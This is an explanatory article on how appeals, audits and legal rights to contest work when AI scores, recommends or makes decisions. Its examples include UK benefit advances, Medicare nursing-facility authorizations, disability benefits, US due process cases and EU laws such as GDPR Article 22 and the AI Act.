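# Appeals and error correction for decisions made with AI

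## What is an appeal, and where does AI enter a decision?

An appeal is a request to review a decision about a person and possibly change it. The request can come from the person affected or from someone acting for them, such as a doctor or lawyer. Many of the rules on appeals date from a time when an official read the file and wrote the decision letter. Government agencies, health insurers, lenders and online platforms now also use artificial intelligence to make or inform these decisions. Software scores applications for fraud risk, estimates how much care a patient needs, or releases a payment with no person involved. Some of the resulting decisions are wrong. The people affected contest some of these errors, and the rest go undetected unless the institution finds them itself.

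### Adverse decisions and errors

An adverse decision refuses, reduces or removes something a person asked for or had, or imposes a penalty. Examples are a rejected benefit claim and an insurer's agreement to pay for only ten of the fourteen therapy sessions a doctor ordered. An adverse decision can be correct, since many people apply for things the rules do not give them. A false denial is a decision to turn down someone who qualifies, and a false grant is a decision to approve someone who does not. Appeals mostly reveal false denials, because people who receive a false grant have no reason to object. The error rate is the share of all decisions of a given kind that are wrong under the rules that apply, including both false denials and false grants, whether or not anyone appeals.

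Someone who knows the rules has to reread the files to count false denials. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) reported that the inspector general of the US health department used expert reviewers to check refusals by private Medicare plans. They found that 13% of the plans' refusals to authorize care in advance were errors. This figure leaves out approvals, so it is not an error rate for all decisions. The causes included clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, demands for unnecessary documents, and mistakes in both manual and computerized review, so the figure mixes human and machine error.

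Automated systems add some sources of error to a decision. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several. Developers may train a system on inaccurate or irrelevant data, or write code that misstates the law. The system's information about the individual may be incomplete. A human may misread an unclear recommendation. A tool that works with probabilities will get a certain percentage of cases wrong even when no one has made a mistake.

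That last point matters most in mass adjudication, the deciding of large numbers of cases under common rules. One example is prior authorization, a health insurer's advance decision on whether it will pay for a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that private Medicare insurers made 52.8 million such decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. If 13% of those refusals were errors, that would be more than half a million false denials. The 13% comes from an older review and may not hold for 2024. KFF's data do not separate the requests that software helped to decide from the rest.

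### The ladder of review

Most systems arrange appeals in levels. The first is usually internal review, in which the body that made the decision reconsiders it. The next is independent review by a tribunal, outside reviewer or court that had no part in the decision, with the courts at the highest level.

In Britain, a person who disputes a benefit decision must ask the department to reconsider it before appealing to an independent tribunal, according to Citizens Advice's *Appealing against a benefit decision*. US disability benefits have more stages of appeal. *Outcome Variation in the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (Meseguer, 2013) describes a reconsideration by a different examiner in the same state agency, a hearing before an administrative law judge (a judge who works inside the executive branch), a review by an Appeals Council and finally a case in federal court. Claimants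 can add new medical evidence along the way, and most don't meet a decision maker face to face until the judge's hearing. The judge may therefore see a fuller file than the first examiner did, or a claimant whose health has worsened.

A complaint concerns how an institution behaved, while an appeal concerns what it decided. *Grievances*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, defines a grievance as an expression of dissatisfaction with any aspect of a health plan's operations or behavior other than a coverage decision. Its examples are rude staff and long waits for an appointment. The British tribunal makes the same distinction. It can change a wrong decision on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, but Turn2us' *Challenging a Universal Credit decision* warns that it cannot deal with delay or poor service.

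What counts as an appeal varies from one system to another. Under the Medicare rules that FindLaw reproduces, a private plan's failure to give its decision on time counts as an adverse decision, which the patient can appeal. But a plan's refusal to treat a request as urgent is handled as a complaint, with an answer due within 24 hours.

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about an organization, typically after its own complaints procedure has failed to settle them. Powers vary, but ombudsmen mostly ask whether the organization acted properly and recommend a remedy such as an apology or compensation. A tribunal asks whether the decision was right and can usually replace it. Someone who was wrongly refused and complains to an ombudsman about slow or confusing software may therefore get an apology without getting the refusal overturned.

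### Three jobs for AI

AI can choose which cases get scrutiny, recommend an outcome to a human who decides, or decide alone. Which of these it does affects what a person can appeal.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to choose cases for review. New claimants of Universal Credit wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance; the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. A model scores these requests for fraud risk. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, high-risk requests go to an employee, mixed with a control group that the model did not select. The employee decides whether to pay without seeing a score or knowing that the model sent the case.

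The model's score is not an adverse decision, so a claimant has nothing to appeal until an employee declines the request. Appeals therefore cannot correct some of the model's effects. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees then rejected flagged requests from the two groups at equivalent rates. An honest claimant whose request is flagged and then approved by an employee waits a median of one day longer than a claimant whose request goes through automatically. The delay is short, but that claimant has no refusal to challenge, and appeals would not reveal an unequal pattern of flagging.

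It is not entirely clear whether claimants can appeal after a refusal. DWP states that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard". The charity Turn2us says in *How do I challenge a Universal Credit advance decision?*, which it reviewed in February 2026, that claimants can ask for a reconsideration but have no right of appeal if it fails. The Turn2us advice is more specific, and DWP's statement is consistent with it only if "appealed" includes internal review. Claimants may also make another request.

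The clearest current example of AI that recommends is naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that handles requests for nursing facility stays on behalf of private Medicare plans. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT that naviHealth "uses artificial intelligence to examine people's care needs". Federal rules keep a human in the decision, at least formally. A physician or other qualified health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it, according to the text FindLaw gives as of January 2025.

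The patient appeals the plan's refusal, and the software's output is at most one part of how the plan reached it. The reviewer decides whether the patient qualifies, so the patient can win without proving that the software was at fault. Landau and colleagues conclude that if the legal standard is medical necessity, the factors the software uses cannot be the only way to show it, and a person contesting the decision must be free to raise others. They add that where a tool works in the background, people need some way to tell that it affected them before they can contest its part in the result.

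Cases of AI deciding alone are harder to find. A mild example comes from the same British advances, where a request is approved automatically if none of the department's fraud controls marks it as high risk. DWP insists that there is "no automated decision making by the model", which is fair in the sense that the model never refuses anybody. But money goes out without a person looking at the request, and a low score from the model is one of the conditions. Nobody appeals an approval, so only the department's own checks can catch false grants among these payments. If a system refused people by itself, they could appeal where the law allowed it, but the reviewer might be the first person to read the case.

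### A nursing facility stay, from request to outside review

Medicare is the public health insurance program for older Americans and some younger people with disabilities. Under Medicare Advantage, private plans provide this insurance with public money and under federal rules. These plans now cover more than half of people in Medicare, and 95% of their members in 2026 belong to a plan that requires prior authorization for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy after an illness, injury or operation.

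One patient in the review APTA reported was in hospital, recovering from a skin infection and pressure ulcers, and could not walk. The plan refused to cover a transfer to a nursing facility but later reversed its decision. Under the 2026 rules, a case like this would go as follows.

The hospital, the nursing facility or the patient asks the plan to authorize the stay. The plan may decide the request itself or hand it to a contractor, and if AI is used, it is used at this step. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 companies. In June 2024 they refused 12% of requests for nursing facility admission, and naviHealth processed half of all the requests. The inspector general's summary does not describe AI's part in the refusals, so although AI was present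 in the system, the figures do not measure what it did.

If the plan refuses, it must send a written notice in readable language that gives the specific reasons and explains how to appeal, including how to get a fast decision. The patient, a representative or the patient's physician then has 65 days to ask the plan to reconsider, and the plan must agree to urgent handling if a physician asks for it, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*. Someone who took no part in the refusal must conduct the reconsideration. If the dispute is about medical necessity, that person must be a physician with suitable expertise, according to an older text of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and responsibility for reconsiderations*. Patients and their providers appealed only 18% of the nursing facility refusals that HHS OIG studied, but the companies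 reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

If the plan upholds any part of its refusal, it must send the file to an outside reviewer under contract to the government, without the patient having to ask, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. Since May 1, 2026, that reviewer has been C2C Innovative Solutions, which took over from Maximus. But if the plan dismisses the appeal instead of ruling on it, the file goes to the reviewer only if the patient asks the reviewer within 65 days to examine the dismissal.

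A patient who loses there can appeal to a judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, and then a federal court. The table gives the time limits for a request made before the care begins, and the minimum amounts in dispute for 2026 from CMS's *Medicare Managed Care (Part C)*. The CMS chart still lists 14 days for a standard first decision, but KFF reports that the limit for prior authorization fell to 7 days in January 2026.

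| Stage | Who decides | Urgent | Standard | Minimum in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Plan or its contractor | 72 hours | 7 days | None |
| Reconsideration | Plan | 72 hours | 30 days | None |
| Outside review | C2C Innovative Solutions | 72 hours | 30 days | None |
| Hearing | Administrative law judge | No statutory limit | No statutory limit | $200 |
| Council review | Medicare Appeals Council | No statutory limit | No statutory limit | None |
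| Lawsuit | Federal district court | – | – | $1,960 |

An urgent case can take about 10 days before the outside reviewer rules, including a day for the plan to forward the file. A standard case can take 67 days. These figures exclude extensions and the time the patient takes to file. The patient spends at least some of the wait in the hospital. KFF puts the average delay after a first refusal of care following a hospital stay at five to six days. Many members owe a daily hospital charge in the meantime.

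### Contestation and recourse

Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong or unjustified, as the nursing facility patient is doing. An appeal is the main formal way to do this. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision later, without claiming that the first one was wrong. Both can start from the same refusal letter, and a person who needs one can easily be offered the other.

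Suppose a lender's software rejects anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of income. An applicant earns $4,000 a month, the file shows payments of $1,800, and the software rejects the application at 45%. If the file is accurate, the lender has applied its rule correctly. It would then help the applicant to know that payments of $1,600 or less would pass, and paying off a credit card to get there is recourse. But if $300 of those payments are for a car loan that the applicant finished repaying last year, the true figure is 37.5%, and the applicant should contest the rejection as a false denial. Advice to pay down debt would make the applicant pay for the lender's mistake and leave the repaid loan in the file for the next application. The applicant might also contest the 40% rule itself, arguing that it breaks the law or has little to do with who repays, and correcting the file would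 not answer that objection.

Recourse is of little use to the hospital patient, who has little control over how much nursing they need, but the hospital can send better paperwork. KFF notes that when a plan reverses a refusal on appeal, the first request may have lacked the documents to justify the care. In such a case, the patient's condition has not changed and the plan may have read the original file correctly, but it still refused a stay to someone who qualified for it.

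## What is an appeal for?

Whether that plan made a mistake depends on what its decision was for. The plan succeeded if it only had to apply its rules to the file, but failed if it had to get patients the care they need. In the first case, the appeal is for checking how someone read the file, and in the second, it is for finding out what the patient needs.

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, found the same disagreement among critics of US disability benefits. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), he sorted their views into three models of administrative justice. He defined administrative justice as the features of a decision process that give people reasons to accept its results.

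### Mashaw's three models and Adler's additions

The goal of bureaucratic rationality is to separate true claims from false ones, accurately and at a reasonable cost. Lawmakers have already settled who deserves the benefit, so junior officials can decide cases by following clear rules, with as little discretion as possible. Halliday and Scott explain in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice* that the process is legitimate because it correctly carries out society's choices and saves resources for other purposes. An error is a wrong fact or a misapplied rule, and internal review suits this model well because another official can check for both.

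Professional treatment aims to meet the needs of the person asking, and a professional makes the decision. Medicine is the standard example. Mashaw called the professional's conclusions "as much art as science" and open to revision when the person's condition changes or a therapy fails. Their legitimacy comes from expertise and from a relationship of service. The appropriate way to challenge them is to seek a second opinion or complain to a professional body.

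Under the moral judgment model, the claimant asserts a right that someone disputes. The decision-maker acts like a judge and must settle questions that facts alone don't answer, such as what is reasonable or who deserves support. People have reason to accept the result if they had a full and equal opportunity to make their case. Appeals naturally go to a court or tribunal.

Disability decisions draw on all three models. They depend on medical facts, they affect people who need care, and, as the National Academies observe, even the most carefully written standards leave some room for human judgment. Mashaw found each model attractive but thought the logic of any one tended to exclude the others, so that one usually dominates in practice.

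Michael Adler, of the University of Edinburgh, added three more models in 2003 to reflect changes in how governments run public services. In the managerial model, managers are free to run their departments but must meet performance standards, and the remedy for failure is publicity. In the consumerist model, the measure of a service is whether its users are satisfied. Dissatisfied users can complain and may get compensation. In the market model, dissatisfied users can take their business to another provider or sue under private law. According to Arvind, Halliday and Stirton (2024), in *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems*, Adler also matched the remedies above to Mashaw's models.

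Some scholars doubt that Adler's additions belong on the same list. Administrative Law Matters' *Thinking about Administrative Justice* argues that they mostly concern management and redress rather than how an official decides a case. That seems right for first decisions, since a customer satisfaction survey doesn't change how a doctor reads an X-ray. But Arvind and colleagues reply that Adler was describing whole systems, including what happens after a refusal. This wider view is more useful for a question about appeals.

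### One refusal, six remedies

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for disability benefits. An AI tool summarizes her medical records and recommends refusal on the grounds that she could do a desk job. An examiner agrees, and the refusal letter reaches her after seven months. The summary left out a specialist's report that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes.

| Model | Remedy | What the worker gets |
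|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality | Another examiner checks the summary against the records | A new decision if the missing report changes the answer |
| Professional treatment | A second doctor examines her | A fresh view of her needs, perhaps including treatment or retraining |
| Moral judgment | An independent tribunal hears her | A chance to describe her pain and dispute the desk-job finding |
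| Managerial | The agency publishes the tool's error rate and its own delays | Nothing directly, though managers come under pressure |
| Consumerist | She complains about the service | An apology or compensation for the delay, but no change to the refusal |
| Market | She goes elsewhere or sues under private law | Little, because the state runs only one such program |

An agency could offer any one of these remedies and believe it had dealt with the problem. The bureaucratic remedy looks best for this worker, since the error is a missing document, which an internal reviewer can find quickly. But a reviewer who reads the same AI summary instead of opening the records will probably repeat the mistake.

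The internal reviewer would have been less useful if the summary had been complete. The specialist might say that the worker can sit for an hour, while the worker says she can do so only on good days. Whether that counts as being able to work is partly a judgment about how much pain an employer and a benefit system may expect someone to bear. The worker may want to explain her condition in person, and a letter confirming that the agency read every page won't satisfy her. Arvind and colleagues make the general point that a system's designers and users may have different ideas of what makes a decision acceptable.

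AI fits most easily into the bureaucratic model, because software can apply the same instructions to every file at low cost. An agency that follows this model will tend to treat errors as faults in the tool and hearings as an expensive source of inconsistency. The models can still be combined. Adler and Henman, in *Justice Beyond the Courts*, describe procedural justice in social security as a set of trade-offs among all six models, and the American disability system combines an examiner's reconsideration with a judge's hearing.

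### When must the hearing come first?

The moral judgment model has had much of its influence in the United States through constitutional law. The due process clauses bar the government from taking a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether New York City could stop welfare payments before holding a hearing.

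One of the case's twenty named plaintiffs, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he maintained that he didn't use drugs. After the lawsuits began, the city adopted a procedure that gave recipients a letter with reasons and seven days to ask a higher official for a review. They could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

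The Court held that the city must offer a hearing before it cut off anyone's welfare. An eligible person who lost welfare might have nothing to live on while waiting, and the daily search for food and shelter would make it harder to fight the decision. The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, but recipients had to be told the reasons in advance and be allowed to speak directly to the decision maker, question adverse witnesses, and bring a lawyer. The decision maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing.

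The Court considered letters inadequate because many recipients could not write effectively and had no professional help. Letters also did not let recipients adapt their arguments to the official's apparent concerns. Recipients could not rely on the caseworker to speak for them either, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them. An official who reads only an AI summary similarly gets the claimant's side secondhand.

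Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed to be ineligible, including some who had committed fraud, and would rarely get the money back. The majority accepted the cost of paying some ineligible people for longer so that eligible people would not lose support by mistake.

Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached a different result in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency collected a questionnaire from him and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then concluded that he had recovered. He replied in writing that the agency had described one of his conditions wrongly and already had enough evidence of his disability. The government stopped his benefits, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing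 first.

He lost by six votes to two. The majority set out three factors for judges to weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of any added safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

On the first factor, the majority reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, so losing them for a time would usually do less harm. A claimant who won later would receive back pay. On the second, it thought that doctors' reports were well suited to written review and that a hearing would add less than in welfare cases, where an official may have to judge whether someone is telling the truth. On the third, it feared that almost everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued in the meantime. It warned that the money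 for this might in the end come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

The majority admitted that the wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called the assumption of limited harm speculative. He noted that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

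### The balance in numbers

The Court did not write its test as a formula, and it held that financial cost alone should not control the outcome. Still, an inequality captures most of the reasoning. A safeguard is worth requiring if

(p₀ − p₁) × S > C

where p₀ is the probability of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, p₁ is the probability with the safeguard, S is the harm that a wrongful loss does, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case.

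Suppose an agency uses AI to help decide whose disability benefits to end. When claimants can respond only in writing, 8% of its terminations are wrong, and a prior hearing would cut this to 5%. Losing a year's benefits and getting them back later does $6,000 worth of harm. A hearing costs $400, including payments to ineligible people while they wait. It would prevent an expected 0.03 × $6,000, or $180, of harm, so the test does not require one. If the claimant has no other income and would lose their home, the harm might be $20,000. A hearing would then prevent $600 of expected harm, so the agency should hold it before ending benefits. The Court saw roughly this difference between the two cases.

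The result also depends on how accurate the tool is. If a software update raises the error rate of the written procedure to 15% and hearings still bring it down to 5%, the benefit of a hearing for the first claimant rises to $600 as well. An agency that has never measured its tool's errors cannot tell whether the benefit is large enough to justify a hearing.

The Supreme Court had this problem in 1976. The parties offered reversal rates as evidence of error, and these were 58.6% for appealed reconsideration decisions but 3.3% overall. If we used these rates as the fall in error in the example above, a hearing that cost $400 would be worth $3,516 at the first rate and $198 at the second. The majority considered the rates relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. That was sensible, but it meant that the judges relied on their general impression of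 medical documents for the most important number in the test.

Mashaw makes a more basic complaint in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, which is that the test focuses on technique and neglects the question of what due process is supposed to protect. Accuracy is one answer, but dignity and equality are others, and the test leaves out both of these.

The formula leaves out dignity because it gives a hearing no value unless the hearing changes results. If p₀ and p₁ are equal, the left side is zero, so the formula counts no loss when an agency ends someone's benefits without listening to them. Mashaw developed an alternative in a later book, which Cass (1986) reviewed. The alternative starts from respect for individuals and holds that the state should not use its power to subject one person to the will of another. On this view, people have a claim to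 consistent decisions that they can understand and take part in. Accuracy still matters, because arbitrary decisions make it impossible to plan a life, but it is not the only purpose.

The formula leaves out equality because it uses averages. In the example, hearings cut errors by three percentage points. Suppose they do nothing for 90% of claimants but cut errors by 30 points for the other 10%, whose handwritten medical records the software reads badly. A hearing is worth $1,800 to a person in that group, well above its cost, but the average value is still $180, so nobody gets one. The *Mathews* majority accepted this kind of result when it wrote that due process rules follow "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". If an agency knew that the affected group existed, it could offer hearings only to people in that group.

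Mashaw's alternative still requires officials to weigh one person's claim to respect against other claims, and he offers no scale for doing so. Cass adds that a hearing does not necessarily show more respect than a rule that elected representatives chose, and he considers the attempt at a general theory the least successful part of the book. But the inequality has a similar weakness. Somebody has to decide that a year without benefits does $6,000 worth of harm, and the dollar figure can make that value judgment look like a measurement.

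### Does the chance to appeal make a decision seem fairer?

If people value being heard for its own sake, they might consider a decision fairer when they can contest it, whether or not they expect to win. Experiments with algorithmic decisions give this idea mixed support.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested how explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest the decision affected 267 people's perceptions of fairness in a loan application scenario, with high and low stakes. The chance to contest improved ratings of the procedure's fairness. Explanations improved people's ratings of the information they received. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

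*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment about content moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal at all. None of them improved ratings of fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or people's sense of control. In their appeals, many participants disputed more than the individual decision. They questioned the goal of moderating content, the use of automation, and the consistency of the whole system, and an appeal that can only change one outcome does not answer those objections.

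No participant in either experiment went months without an income, so the results may not carry over to benefits decisions. Perceived fairness is also a risky target for an agency, because a polite procedure that never reverses a decision could make refusals easier to accept without correcting any errors.

### Individual appeals or checks on the system

*In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* includes an objection by Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien that Mashaw and Adler consider justice from the position of the individual in all their models. AI has made this a practical dispute, because one faulty tool can affect thousands of people in the same way.

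In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people should have a right to contest particular decisions made with AI, modeled on due process but adapted to digital systems. American proposals for regulating AI had focused largely on rules for whole systems, often applied before anyone uses them, and Kaminski and Urban want this right in addition to those rules. They note that the European Union already recognizes such a right.

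They also show that the right can take very different forms. It may rest on precise rules or broad standards, and it may guarantee mainly a procedure or also establish substantive rights. For the warehouse worker, a precise rule might give the agency thirty days to answer her, while a standard might promise "meaningful" review and leave others to decide what that means. A purely procedural right would get someone to reconsider her case, and a substantive right could also specify when the agency must change its decision.

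Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* objects to individual appeals and favors audits instead. One of its main examples is the International Baccalaureate, which canceled its final exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students from coursework and past data. Students could not appeal the predictive part of their grades. The essay argues that a right to appeal might have made things worse, because wealthier families would probably have used it more, including for grades that were already correct. If reviewers had raised some of those grades by mistake, the total number of errors could have gone up.

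For example, suppose sixty families appeal, and twenty of the grades are too low while the other forty are correct. If reviewers correct fifteen of the twenty but also raise twenty of the forty correct grades, the appeals remove fifteen errors and add twenty. If the reviewers wrongly raised only ten of the forty, the number of errors would fall by five. So the objection depends on who appeals and how accurate the reviewers are, and the essay gives no figures for either in the exam case.

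The essay does offer more general evidence about reviewers, citing research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 to argue that adding human review to a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. But its figures from Michigan suggest the opposite. A system called MiDAS flagged 40,195 unemployment claims there as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of those flags were false. When humans worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. That is still a terrible result, and these people were making first decisions, not hearing appeals, but the case is hard to use as a warning against human involvement.

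The essay's stronger point is that appeals can leave an unfair distribution of errors in place even if every reviewer is perfect. If the tool gave inflated grades to students at wealthy schools, those students would not appeal them. Other wealthy students would appeal grades that were too low and have them corrected, and the advantage would remain. The essay therefore argues for a different right, to a decision by a well-calibrated instrument. An auditor or ombudsman would enforce it by examining the tool's error rate and which groups bear the errors, and by requiring the designer to justify the design against the best available technology.

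Kaminski and Urban's position suggests a reply, since they never proposed that appeals replace audits. An audit might find that an agency wrongly refuses 5% of disability claims, but the people refused still get no benefits unless the agency reopens their cases. If the auditor examined only a sample, the audit may not even identify them. Unequal use of appeals is a reason to help more people appeal and to audit as well. Taking away the right to appeal would leave the warehouse worker waiting for an auditor to notice the missing report.

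A defender of audits could answer that people would still have unequal money and confidence to use a right to appeal, and that agencies may cite appeals as a reason not to look for errors themselves. The second is a serious risk, but an agency can avoid it without abolishing appeals.

Each kind of review also needs information from the other. Arvind and colleagues note that appeals about individual cases can help shape the whole system, while Psyche's essay warns that complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture of it. For example, if the worker wins because the tool omitted her specialist's report, the agency learns of a fault it might not have found in its overall statistics. But it still doesn't know how many other files have the same gap, and because most of those claimants may never appeal, it would have to search the old cases itself to find them.

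## What rights to contest does the law now give?

Many rights to appeal apply whether or not AI was used. The patient who was refused a nursing facility stay and the claimant who was refused disability benefits can appeal either way, and an American agency that ends someone's welfare must still give them the hearing that due process requires. People refused by a lender, an employer or an online platform have usually had much less legal basis for contesting the decision. Newer laws give them some rights, but most of these apply only if software played a defined part in the decision. A person's right to contest can therefore depend on what an employee did with the software's output.

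### The European rule on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view, and ask for a human at the organization to intervene. When it relies on a law, that law must contain its own safeguards.

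Article 22 gives people a right to internal review, but it doesn't require a reviewer who had no part in the original decision or set a standard for when the reviewer must change the result. An organization normally has one month to answer a request. If it doesn't answer in time, the person can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. The authority can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a lender to carry out the review, but it does not decide who should get a loan.

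Article 22, including its right to contest, applies only to solely automated decisions, so an organization can argue that it doesn't apply if an employee confirms each of the software's refusals. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was more than symbolic.

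### How far SCHUFA closes the gap

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weights of the different factors secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

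The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that people would otherwise have no protection, because the scoring company could deny having made a decision and the bank would not know how the score was produced. Article 22 therefore now covers such a score even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

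One limit of the ruling is that the Court gave no threshold for "draws strongly". If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and 10% of those with high scores, the score plainly matters a great deal. If the figures are 60% and 30%, it is much less clear whether the bank draws strongly on the score. An applicant sees only their own refusal and cannot work out either figure.

The ruling also gives the applicant rights against SCHUFA, the scoring company, which cannot grant the loan. If the applicant proves that the score is based on someone else's debt, SCHUFA must correct the data and generally has to tell the bank. But Article 22 does not require the bank to reconsider an application that its own employee refused.

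Whether the ruling helps is less certain when an organization runs its own scoring tool. The Court worried that if one company produced the score and another made the decision, neither would be responsible. That problem doesn't arise when the same lender does both. A later court could still apply the broad reading of "decision" to an internal score. But that reading would be hard to apply to a model like the one Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses to select requests for benefit advances, because the employee who decides never sees the score.

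A second ruling, from February 2025, strengthened the position of people who do fall under Article 22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company might satisfy the duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The Court linked this explanation to the right to contest, because a person who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can hardly dispute it.

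In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says the proposal aims to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. Under the proposal, an organization could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to replacing the prohibition. A later draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to remove the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

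Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the package's two halves had "diverged sharply" and that negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the AI half in May. That half became law in July without changing Article 22, so the existing text still applies.

### Three EU laws with a wider trigger

The EU's AI Act uses a broader test than the GDPR. Article 86 covers decisions that an organization makes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, which can include decisions that a human signs. The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum. People can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article doesn't require anyone to review the decision,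 so they need another law to contest it with the explanation. If they don't receive an explanation, they can complain to the authority that supervises AI products. Each country sets its own penalties.

On paper, the right to an explanation in Article 86 began on August 2, 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI half of the omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Article 86 is also not among the exceptions to the general start date in the consolidated text that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces.

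The right to an explanation under Article 86 may have little practical effect until the other duties begin. The omnibus postpones both the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and the developer's duty to supply instructions. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that these instructions should give the organization using the system the information it needs for an explanation. The omnibus also exempts organizations using high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed duties start, unless the design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, the exemption covers almost every high-risk system in use today. A court could read it more narrowly because the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86, but anyone who relies on that article now should expect a dispute over whether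 it applies.

The Digital Services Act gives a much fuller right, which applies whether or not AI was involved. Since February 2024, Article 20 has required online platforms, except small ones, to let users challenge decisions to remove or hide their posts, suspend their accounts, or stop them earning money, if the platform acted because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. People who reported a post can also challenge the platform's refusal to act. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds for thinking the decision unfounded. Qualified staff must supervise the review, and the platform cannot decide the complaint by automated means alone.

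Under Article 21, a user can also take the dispute to any suitable independent body that a national regulator has certified, for free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. The user can still go to court, and regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

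The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It applies to decisions that an automated system makes or supports, so a platform can't avoid it by having an employee sign off. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned written reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent a recurrence, including changing the system or ceasing to use it where necessary, and few other laws require a company to fix its software as a result of an individual appeal.

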